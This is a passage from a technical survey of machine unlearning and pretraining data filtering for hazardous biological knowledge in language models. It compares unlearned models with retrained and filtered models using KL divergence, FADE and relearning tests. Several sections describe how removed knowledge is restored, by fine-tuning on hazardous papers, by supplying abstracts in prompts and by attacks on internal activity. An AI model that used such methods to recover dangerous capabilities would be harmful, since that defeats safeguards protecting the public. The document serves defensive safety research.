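| Prompts | Ordinary biology questions, grouped by topic | A fixed list of hazardous questions and rewordings, including the one in the example |
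| Divergence and direction | KL(unlearned ‖ original), over whole answers | KL(unlearned ‖ retrained), over the four kinds of answer |
| Tolerance | 0.01 nats on average within each topic | 0.02 nats on each question |
| Evidence | Answers sampled from the unlearned model, with their probabilities under both models | Sampled answers from both models, sorted into the four kinds, before and after fine-tuning on the forget set |

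Suppose the unlearned model answers the hazardous question correctly 7% of the time, gives a plausible wrong answer 70% of the time, refuses 22% of the time and produces gibberish 1% of the time. The removal divergence is

$$0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.05}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.74}+0.22\ln\frac{0.22}{0.20}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01}\approx 0.006\text{ nats},$$

which is well within the tolerance. The model's divergence from the original on this question is 0.67 nats, but that doesn't count against it, because the preservation claim doesn't cover this question. The unchanged original fails the removal test with a divergence of 1.17 nats, and a model that always refuses fails with 1.61. Even a model that never gives the correct answer, and otherwise keeps the retrained model's proportions, fails with 0.05. A developer might reasonably decide to release that last model anyway, but should then claim that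 it is safer than the retrained model, not that it matches it.

Evidence of preservation is easy to collect because both models exist. For each sampled answer, the developer computes the log of the ratio of its probability under the unlearned model to its probability under the original, then averages the results. If the true divergence is about 0.01 nats and the drift is fairly even, these log-ratios typically vary by about 0.14. A hundred answers would therefore leave an uncertainty larger than the tolerance, while 10,000 answers per topic would reduce it to about 0.0014 nats. Averaging each topic separately makes a large loss in virology harder to miss among thousands of unrelated questions.

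For removal, 70 correct answers in 1,000 samples would put the true rate between about 5.5% and 8.7%, with 95% confidence. The tolerance also has to be larger than the variation between retraining runs, or a retrained model could fail the test.

The removal test in the table compares the models after fine-tuning because matching answers don't show that the knowledge has left the weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this with a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean text, and a retrained model trained only on the English. The researchers used KL divergence to train the original model to match the retrained model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the matched model relearned it significantly faster. It would therefore have failed the table's test, even though it would have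 passed one based on answers alone.

For a large language model, the developer usually has no retrained model to sample from, so the removal column needs a substitute. Any error in the substitute carries over to the claim. If the substitute answers the hazardous question correctly 15% of the time when the true retrained model would manage 5%, an unlearned model could match the substitute perfectly and still give the harmful answer three times as often as the true retrained model would. Some researchers avoid estimating the retrained model by setting an acceptable rate of harmful answers and looking for the model nearest to the original that meets it. The result is a claim about safety, not about what the model would have been without the hazardous data.

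## Experiments in which the retrained model exists

Researchers can avoid needing a substitute for the retrained model by choosing what the model has to forget. As in TOFU, they can fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to unlearn a few of them. Because the facts were invented after pretraining, the pretraining corpus doesn't contain them, and the retrained model only needs a separate fine-tuning run without the forget set. For TOFU's largest forget set, that run uses 3,600 questions and answers instead of 4,000 and takes little enough compute to repeat with several random seeds.

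An experimenter who has both models can test a removal claim directly. The results so far are mostly discouraging, and some cast doubt on the measurements as well as the unlearning methods.

### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained knowledge

Hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, but these experiments don't test the unlearning of pretrained knowledge. *PULSE* (2025) points out that the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and MLLMU-Bench test only the unlearning of fine-tuned knowledge.

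Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge do seem to behave differently. Chew and colleagues compared real faces with synthetic ones, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. With identical NPO settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared invented people with celebrities on Llama-2-7B, using the same number of questions for each person, and also found the fine-tuned knowledge more fragile.

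Chew and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, whereas pretrained knowledge is entangled with everything else the model learned. The experiments are probably also easier than the real task because the experimenter has a complete list of the texts that taught the invented facts, which nobody has for a subject spread over a pretraining corpus. Another likely reason is that a model can rarely deduce an invented author's birthplace from other text, but may well be able to reconstruct a fact about virology.

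*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the real case by pretraining models in pairs. The two models in a pair are the same size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and train on the same 100 or 500 billion tokens, except that one model's corpus also contains inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The model trained without the insertions serves as the retrained model for the other. To keep the inserted text out of its training data, the researchers first deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions.

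The inserted text makes up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and some passages appear up to 256 times. The insertions are a good test of unlearning memorised text but a weaker test of unlearning hazardous knowledge, because the experimenters know exactly where each passage is and the rest of the corpus doesn't depend on it. Models trained on filtered corpora address that problem but cost much more to produce.

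### FADE and forget quality

Cho and colleagues designed a measure for experiments with a retrained model, which they call FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). It is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathrm{KL}(\text{retrained}\,\|\,\text{unlearned})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{unlearned}\,\|\,\text{retrained}).$$

Cho and colleagues estimated each term from answers sampled from the model listed first in that term. Since the answers come from the models and not from a fixed list, a method can't get a good score just by avoiding certain wordings. Retrained models also differ from each other, so they retrained with three random seeds and used the distance between the resulting models as a baseline.

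They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of it with five methods. None came close to the baseline. Gradient ascent moved the model further and further from the retrained one, and adding ordinary training on the retain set didn't prevent this. NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) often levelled off far from the baseline.

TOFU's own score, forget quality, was much more favourable. It uses a "truth ratio" for each question: the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value, so zero is a perfect match and large negative numbers are a poor match.

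Gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the unlearned model still recited some of the forgotten answers word for word. Asked about one author's parents, it correctly gave a florist and a game developer. When Cho and colleagues put the original answers in place of the paraphrases, the same model's forget quality was −31.05. (One per cent of TOFU is 40 questions, and a test on 40 ratios per model can't go below about −22.7, so that figure must involve more ratios or a larger forget set.)

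The score of −5.03 fails the test because it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which is strong evidence that the two models differ. It is a mistake to treat an improvement in the score as success.

As an example of this distance, the table gives the negative log-probability, in nats, of three answers to one question about the profession of an invented author's father. Retrained models A, B and C differ only in their random seeds.

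| Answer | A | B | C | After DPO | After NPO | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| Dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 1,736 |

All three answers are the kind of wrong guess a retrained model makes, and the unlearned models almost never give them. After gradient ascent, the model mostly repeats the word "narratives". After DPO, it sometimes answers that it doesn't know, but two of its three most likely answers correctly identify the father as a civil engineer.

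Cho and colleagues describe the retrained models as consistent with one another. They are compared with the unlearned models, but A gives the videographer answer about 30% of the time and C about 0.2%. For the dietitian, C's figure is closer to DPO's than to A's.

### What a larger distance means

Cho and colleagues conclude that many methods leave a model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. This weakens any claim that these methods are equivalent to retraining, but it doesn't mean that the model has more knowledge or is more dangerous.

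In the four-answer example, the original model's FADE is 1.92. An unlearned model that produces gibberish 97% of the time and each of the other three answers 1% of the time has a FADE of about 8.2, even though it gives the harmful answer 60 times less often than the original. FADE is very sensitive to answers that one model gives and the other almost never does, so broken output can raise it more than any reduction in knowledge lowers it.

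The results may also depend on the training settings. Cho and colleagues followed the common practice of using the same learning rate and number of passes for all five methods. Chew and colleagues show that this can be misleading. In their tests, one method clearly beat another at a learning rate of 0.00001 but clearly lost to it at 0.00005. Some of the TOFU methods might have stayed closer to the retrained model with gentler settings, but tuning alone probably wouldn't have brought them to the baseline.

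The image experiments showed the same pattern with different methods. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures in 50 styles, and retrained models without the styles of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. For Monet, FADE between the model and its retrained counterpart was 84 before unlearning and between 172 and 335 afterward, compared with 0.27 between two retrained models. All four methods increased FADE for all three painters. After unlearning with EDiff, the benchmark's style classifier failed to detect the unlearned style at least 98% of the time, but EDiff had the largest FADE for every painter.

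For these retrained models, the three styles were excluded only from the fine-tuning data. Stable Diffusion's pretraining images almost certainly included real paintings by all three artists. In an experiment like this, "never saw the data" applies only to the last stage of training, and both the original and the retrained model include whatever the base model had already learned.

### Restoring and suppressing

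Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, compared two approaches to unlearning in 45 "cells", using nine language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with five random seeds each. In each cell, they produced the original model by continuing a base model's pretraining on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented nonsense facts, four to forget and four to keep. They produced the retrained model by running the same sequence without the four facts to forget.

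The four facts to keep prevent a method from succeeding by simply going back to the base model, which has a loss of 6.6 nats on them compared with 2.4 for the retrained model. (Loss here is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so lower means that the model knows the fact better.)

They produced 820 candidate unlearned models. Gradient ascent and NPO try to suppress the forgotten facts. The other methods try to restore the behaviour that the model had before learning them:

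- KL reversion trains the model to match the base model on the forget facts and the original model on the retained ones. This is the choice of reference by prompt described earlier, with the base model standing in for the retrained one.
- Task-vector negation trains a copy of the base model on the forget facts alone, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.
- A third method, which works on only some of the models, switches off selected weights.

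For the same amount of forgetting, KL reversion and task-vector negation ended about 2 to 4 nats from the retrained model, and the suppressing methods ended about 5 to 7 nats from it. The gap remained across 32 combinations of settings for gradient ascent and NPO. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the distances were much smaller but the ratio between them was larger, with KL reversion at about 0.1 nats and the suppressing methods at 0.7 to 1.2.

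Yang and Yeung had computed these distances on phrasings used during training or unlearning. To check the measurement, they then asked about the same facts in new words, and found that candidates that had looked adequate still retained much of the information. The candidates' loss on the forget facts was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts that the model had never learned, which makes the correct answer about 17 times as likely.

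The problem affected most candidates from gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion, of which 77–87% failed a test for remaining knowledge. KL reversion is also one of the two methods behind the twofold advantage, so part of that advantage probably comes from training on the same phrasings used for scoring. Forgetting carried over to new phrasings much better with methods that edit the weights directly, but these methods damaged the retained facts more.

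Chew and colleagues saw a similar gap with images, where forgetting often looked more complete on the pictures used for unlearning than on new pictures of the same concepts. Evidence for a removal claim should therefore include rewordings that were not used in unlearning, because an unlearned model can match the retrained one on every test question and still answer a paraphrase.

### Tests that the retrained model fails

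The test for remaining knowledge compares each candidate's loss on the forget facts with its loss on similar facts it was never trained on, after adjusting for how difficult each fact is for the base model. If the forget facts consistently rank lower in adjusted loss, knowledge of them remains in the candidate.

Such a test can be useless if it compares too few facts. With four forget facts and four unseen ones, there are only 70 ways to choose which four rank lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. With up to 20 candidates per cell, the correction for multiple comparisons required a p-value of 1/400, so no candidate could have failed, however much it retained. Yang and Yeung instead used 16 unseen facts, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates.

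Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it.

Yang and Yeung originally planned to certify any model that passed this test and met two fixed thresholds. One required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. The other required that the candidate, after being fine-tuned on the forget facts again, come back to within 0.5 nats of the original model on other text. This "round trip" was meant to reveal damage caused by unlearning, which should remain after the model relearned the facts.

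Only three of the 820 candidates passed every test. To check whether the methods were at fault, the researchers ran the retrained model through the same tests, and it passed them all in only 1 of the 45 cells. It passed the knowledge test in 43 cells, but met the retention threshold in 11 and the round-trip threshold in 7. Even the original model usually failed the retention threshold, because it had never learned the retained facts well enough; its median loss on them was 1.20 nats.

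So the thresholds were wrong. A developer without a retrained model could easily set a similar threshold and never find out that a perfect unlearning method would fail it.

### How much retrained models differ

Yang and Yeung measured how much the retrained model varies in order to set better thresholds. For each of the five model families, they rebuilt it three times in one cell and compared the results fact by fact on new phrasings. They defined retraining noise as the gap that 90% of these comparisons stay below. The median across families was 0.93 nats, and the range was 0.82 to 2.92.

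A gap of 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5 in probability. If the same noise applied to the hazardous question in the four-answer example, one retrained model might give the correct answer 5% of the time and another 12.7%. The KL divergence between those two rates is about 0.044 nats, more than twice the 0.02 that the earlier two-part claim allows. If that claim's reference were a single retraining run, some retrained models would fail it. Yong and colleagues define the reference as the whole distribution of retrained models, which avoids this problem but requires training more models.

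More noise also makes a test easier to pass. Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on the retrained model's own results, and allowed each family a tolerance equal to its retraining noise. This time, 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the noisiest retraining, and only 4 would have passed if every family had used the smallest tolerance. Qwen's tolerance of 2.92 nats is larger than the average leftover knowledge the study had found in supposedly adequate candidates.

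The noise estimates are rough because they come from three retraining runs on small models with four facts to forget. The noise could be larger or smaller for a large model trained on a whole corpus.

The best candidates under the new thresholds were on average 0.80 nats from the retrained model on new phrasings. In the same cells, the candidates closest to that model on the trained phrasings were 5.17 nats away on new ones. Yang and Yeung admit that the comparison is partly circular, because they chose the first group using the same measure. The 5.17 figure, which is the more important of the two, doesn't have this problem.

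They also tried to fool their own tests. They took the original model and lowered the score of every token in the forgotten answers by a fixed amount, leaving its knowledge untouched. In 12 of the 45 cells, this model passed every test based on its outputs, because the penalty happened to bring the answers down to roughly the retrained model's level. A relearning test would catch it immediately. (The paper also has a theorem about judging forgetting without a retrained model, which turns on whether the retain set gives the forgotten facts away.)

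### The order of training

Even a perfect measurement doesn't help if the unlearning method lacks the information to determine its target. Without a retaining term, gradient ascent and NPO use only the trained model and the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* shows why this can be too little information when training happens in stages.

Its theorem for linear regression, described earlier, has a short explanation. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the weights of two models that learned the same data in opposite orders. Each gradient ascent step on $k$ forget examples with inputs $X$ and step size $\eta$ stretches this difference, so that after $t$ steps it is

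$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\Big)^{t}\Delta_0 .$$

The correct answers to the forget examples are the same for both models, so they cancel out. The remaining matrix magnifies the difference between the models in every direction that the forget examples cover. If the difference grows by 10% per step, two predictions that start 0.01 apart are about 1.17 apart after 50 steps. Eventually the models are too far apart for both to be near the same retrained model.

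This is a problem only if both models should reach the same retrained model. They should if the forget set is one complete stage, because removing that stage leaves the same training in either order. If the forget set were spread across both stages, each order would have its own retrained model, and the theorem wouldn't rule out each unlearned model matching its own.

The experiments on language models satisfy this condition. The researchers fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on general instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. Then they unlearned the refusals, which is a convenient test, though nobody would want to do it in practice. Leaving out the refusals gives the same retrained model in all four cases, so they could show that the methods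 failed to reach it without training it.

The four versions of each model soon diverged. On Llama-3.1-8B, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. For the two largest models, the effect on accuracy in a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on when they had learned the refusals. Forgetting was slowest for the most recently learned material in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

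Training order also affected whether the forgetting extended to other phrasings of an answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B two phrasings of each harmful answer and then unlearned one of them. The other phrasing stayed likely with four of the six training orders, but both phrasings became unlikely with the remaining two.

It's hard to say how this affects TOFU results. TOFU experiments normally unlearn facts immediately after teaching them, which was the slowest case here, but Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuned knowledge is much easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. The comparison here was between fine-tuning stages, so we can probably infer little from it about pretrained knowledge.

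The impossibility result does not cover methods that use the retain set, certified methods with more access to the data or model, or training procedures designed with later unlearning in mind. These are large exclusions, and they include all eight of the standard baselines mentioned earlier, since each has a retaining term. The paper argues that using enough of the retain set takes more resources as the data become more varied. This argument about resources is plausible, but it is not a proof.

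### Datasets that produce the same model

Information other than training order can also be missing. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that two datasets can produce the same original model but different retrained models. Its simplest example is a classifier that uses the smallest positive example as its cut-off. Suppose the positive examples are 3, 4 and 9 in one dataset, and 3, 8 and 9 in another. Both give a cut-off of 3. Deleting the 3 and retraining gives a cut-off of 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second.

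An unlearning method that has only the model and the deleted example receives the same input in both cases, so its output has the same distribution in both. The output cannot be near 4 and 8 at once, so it is near at least one of them no more than half the time. Suppose that, when asked to delete nothing, the method leaves a model roughly unchanged 99% of the time. The reference output is then away from its target 1% of the time. In at least one of the two cases, the unlearned output is away from that target at least 50% of the time, or at least 50 times as often. With $\delta=0$, no certificate can therefore have an $\varepsilon$ below $\ln 50$, or about 3.9.

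The remedy is to store more information, either in the model or beside it. Radić and colleagues prove that a cut-off learner that can handle deletions of up to $m$ examples must keep on the order of $m$ times as much information about its data as ordinary training would.

Language models memorise far more than one number, so the result doesn't show that unlearning is impossible for them. It does identify something a forget set of pathogen papers can't supply, which is what the rest of the corpus says about the subject. How well the retrained model would answer a hazardous question depends partly on this, and two corpora could differ on it yet produce very similar original models.

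### Same outputs, different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested the best case, in which a developer can match the retrained model's outputs almost perfectly. With the English and Korean models described earlier, the matched model still relearned Korean faster than the retrained one.

As a control, the researchers trained a second network to copy the retrained model's outputs, but started it from random weights. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the retrained model. The two copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the first probably relearned Korean faster because its starting weights already contained Korean.

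The result held in a second setting, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. In both settings, the researchers fine-tuned every model for 500 steps at several learning rates and looked at the most successful attack, so one lucky choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. However, the models were small, and Korean is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

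A guarantee about outputs therefore applies to the model as released, on the prompts it covers. This may be enough for a company that keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune them, but it isn't enough for a model with public weights, because fine-tuning starts from the weights, and two models with identical outputs can have very different weights. A certificate that covers the distribution of weights would still apply after fine-tuning, but no practical certificate of this kind exists for large language models. The alternative is to compare the unlearned and retrained models after fine-tuning, as in the two-part claim, but the result only covers the attacks that someone tried.

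The control suggests how closeness in outputs could be turned into closeness in weights. If a fresh network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, any hazardous knowledge has to pass through those outputs. If they exactly match the retrained model's outputs on all the text used for this training, then learning from either model would produce the same fresh network, on average over random starts.

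With a real unlearning method, the outputs are only approximately right, and small differences can add up over a long training run. In the language experiments, networks trained on the outputs of ordinary unlearned models resisted relearning much better than those models did, sometimes nearly as well as the retrained model. The arithmetic results were weaker for one method, RMU, which had left more of the forbidden skill in place and also damaged addition and subtraction.

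Training a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing the model by the same copying process. With more noise, the model was harder to retrain on the forgotten material but took longer to repair. At the method's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which could matter more than the reduced computation when nobody can find all the hazardous text.

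## Training models on filtered corpora

When a model learned hazardous knowledge in pretraining, the most direct way to get the retrained model is to filter the corpus and train again from scratch. Researchers have done this with language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, a size that is small by current standards but large enough for the unfiltered model to answer some hazardous questions. A filtered model is only as good a reference as its filter, which depends on someone's decision about which text is hazardous.

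### What counts as hazard-free data

Unlike TOFU, a pretraining corpus doesn't come with a list of the facts to forget. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered about 410 million web documents for text related to biological threats. Their best examples of such text were the 24,453 papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark. A filter trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite the papers in those forms and also trained the filter on the rewrites.

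Hazardous and harmless text also occur in the same documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. By their classifier's labels, only about 23% of the documents in their web corpus had no medical tokens, and the documents they flagged as medical were only about half medical. Short fragments can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional quoted phrases.

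"Hazard-free" could therefore mean at least three things:

- The corpus has no text on the hazardous subject.
- The corpus may have text on the subject, but none that states hazardous facts.
- The corpus has no text that makes a model better at answering hazardous questions.

The third definition is closest to what a developer wants, but it could exclude a lot of ordinary science, since a textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells probably helps with some hazardous questions. It also fixes by definition how little hazardous knowledge the retrained model has, which we would like to find out by training it. The first two definitions allow for inferable knowledge, which a model can reconstruct from the retain set even though the text stating it is gone.

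Rathi and Radford use a classifier to look for medical knowledge, and they treat this as an approximation to the third definition. They acknowledge that some text improves a capability without containing the knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from filtered data as an unsolved question.

A developer who has chosen a definition must still choose a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and their loosest removed 0.94%. Each filter leaves a different retain set and so defines a different retrained model. A claim that an unlearned model matches one "trained without the hazardous data" is ambiguous unless the developer also names the filter and the threshold.

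### What a filtered twin shares with the original

A removal claim attributes the difference between the original and the retrained model to the missing data, so nothing else should differ. Call a filtered model that meets this condition a filtered twin. It needs at least the following:

- the same architecture, size and tokenizer as the original
- the same number of training tokens
- replacement text that keeps the mix of subjects similar
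- the same later training stages, with the same filter applied to them.

Filtering shortens the corpus, so training length needs some care. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once. For one filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the final training stage with harmless documents that used similar scientific vocabulary. Without replacements, a filtered model might get worse at science in general, and in a comparison this would look like an effect of losing hazardous knowledge. The phrase "the same procedure without the hazardous data" leaves open whether to use replacements, so a developer should state the choice.

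A single unfiltered stage of training can give a model the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective if it started 40% of the way through training.

The same later training can also affect filtered and unfiltered models differently. After both were trained to refuse medical questions, one kind of filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. Anyone comparing only the finished chat models could mistake some of that refusal for ignorance, so it helps to compare the models before this training too.

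Retrained models vary from run to run, so a single model trained on filtered data isn't enough to describe their distribution. Few groups can afford to train several. Each run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the study's pretraining cost $476,000.

### Filtering text about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues' full filter has two stages:

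1. A keyword search looks for 6,178 terms that another language model extracted from the hazardous papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, which lets through about 92% of the pretraining documents.
2. A classifier reads the rest, and removes any document with a passage that scores above a threshold. The researchers usually set this at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the filter would remove doubtful documents.

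The two stages together took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. Some models were trained on data filtered by the keyword stage alone, which removes every document it flags.

The keyword stage caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. But the corpus is so large that if 1% of the web documents were hazardous, and the keywords worked equally well on them, the filter would still miss about 70,000. Flagging harmless documents is a much more common error. The classifier rated only about one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely hazardous than not, so a keyword-only filter probably removes mostly harmless text.

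The table compares the unfiltered model with four filtered ones. In the multiple-choice test, the model sees all four options. In the cloze test, it never sees the options together, and its answer is the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length. Guessing would score 25% on either test. MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

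| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final stage | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

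All four filters brought the cloze score down to about chance, with little loss of general knowledge. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them, since sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points on 868 multiple-choice questions. The LAMBADA scores vary by almost 7 points. There is no obvious reason why removing virology would help a model finish a story, so retraining noise, or possibly the replacement text, seems a more likely explanation.

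The filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of this could come from knowledge the models could infer or text the filter missed, but a lot of it may be guesswork based on the answer options. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three larger models all answered correctly from the options alone. Those three models had scored 50–55% on the full set this way, so by subtraction they would still score 27–34% on the remaining 868 questions, not far below the filtered models.

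This matters for anyone who uses chance accuracy (25%) as the standard for removal. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. It lowered the multiple-choice score further than filtering did. Circuit breaking looks better if the target is 25%, but the filtered models were trained without most of the hazardous text, so a perfectly unlearned model should score about 35% here.

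### Relearning after filtering

The researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were the most resistant throughout and did much better than circuit breaking. Earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Filler text had a similar effect in the relearning experiments described earlier, where it brought back Harry Potter trivia.

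These results provide a baseline for the relearning test in the earlier two-part claim. An unlearned model needs to relearn only about as slowly as its filtered twin, which doesn't resist relearning forever. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the result as showing that 10,000 steps can restore the lost performance, and estimate that one run costs about $50. That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable papers. Producing the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the harder thing for an attacker to obtain.

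Filtering failed to prevent several things:

- When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together.
- Attacks on the models' internal activity raised the multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, though they failed on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks taught general tricks for multiple-choice questions.
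- Filtering seems less useful against tendencies than against knowledge. Models that other groups trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which filtering appears more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The first failure does not mean that removal failed, because a model that never read about a pathogen can still understand a paragraph about it. A retrained model should therefore do well on this test, and so should a perfectly unlearned one.

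The researchers also added false biology to the final training stage, hoping to reduce the model's knowledge further, but the false documents often raised its WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology helped the model exploit shortcuts in the questions, which is another reason not to treat a difference of a few points on this benchmark as evidence of hazardous knowledge.

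### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's method avoids discarding a whole document because of one paragraph. To label medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

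Labels that identify medical tokens can be used to filter a corpus in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each of them with a placeholder. Only token removal fits the definition of a retrained model. Under loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input while learning to predict the harmless tokens after them, so the final weights depend partly on the forget set.

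The researchers had to draw some debatable boundaries. They counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. They treated biology as a neighbouring subject to preserve.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, they trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than those trained with document filtering. We would expect this if document filtering discards useful biology along with the medicine.

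At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' free-form medical answers as 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

The retrained model's answers depend heavily on the filter. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause and named the bacterium. The document-filtered model answered with other kinds of food poisoning, such as *Salmonella*. The loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with token removal produced a circular passage about cell division. If the four-answer example used these models, some probability would move from "plausible but wrong" to "gibberish" as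 the filter became stricter.

The choice of filter also affects the relearning baseline. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models, and a model unlearned by RMU, on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. An unlearning method that came close to passing a relearning test against the document-filtered model could therefore fail badly against the token-filtered one.

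The RMU model also illustrates why starting further from the original doesn't help. Before fine-tuning, its loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but most of that extra loss disappeared within a few steps.

### Effective compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown on the forget domain. The calculation has three steps:

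1. Train a filtered model with $C_f$ operations, and measure its loss on medical text, $L_f(C_f)$.
2. Find the smaller number of operations, $C_b$, at which an unfiltered model has the same loss, so that $L_b(C_b)=L_f(C_f)$.
3. Divide the first number by the second. The slowdown is $C_f/C_b$.

For their largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. At a slowdown of 7,000, a filtered run of $7\times10^{21}$ operations reaches the same medical loss as an unfiltered run of

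$$\frac{7\times10^{21}}{7{,}000}=10^{18}\text{ operations}.$$

At a slowdown of 30, the same filtered run would match an unfiltered run of about $2.3\times10^{20}$ operations.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less reliable than it looks. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on a number of tokens proportional to its size, so the largest used about $(1{,}816/61)^2$, or 890, times as much compute as the smallest. A model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would use only about an eighth of the smallest model's. To find its loss, the researchers seem to have extended the baseline curve below the range they measured. The document figure of 30 doesn't have this problem.

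The slowdown is also an average over medical text, so it has the same weakness as an average over prompts. A large slowdown is good evidence that a model is generally weak in medicine, but it doesn't give the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by filtering more strictly and training a larger model, though stricter filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

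### Filtering viral proteins

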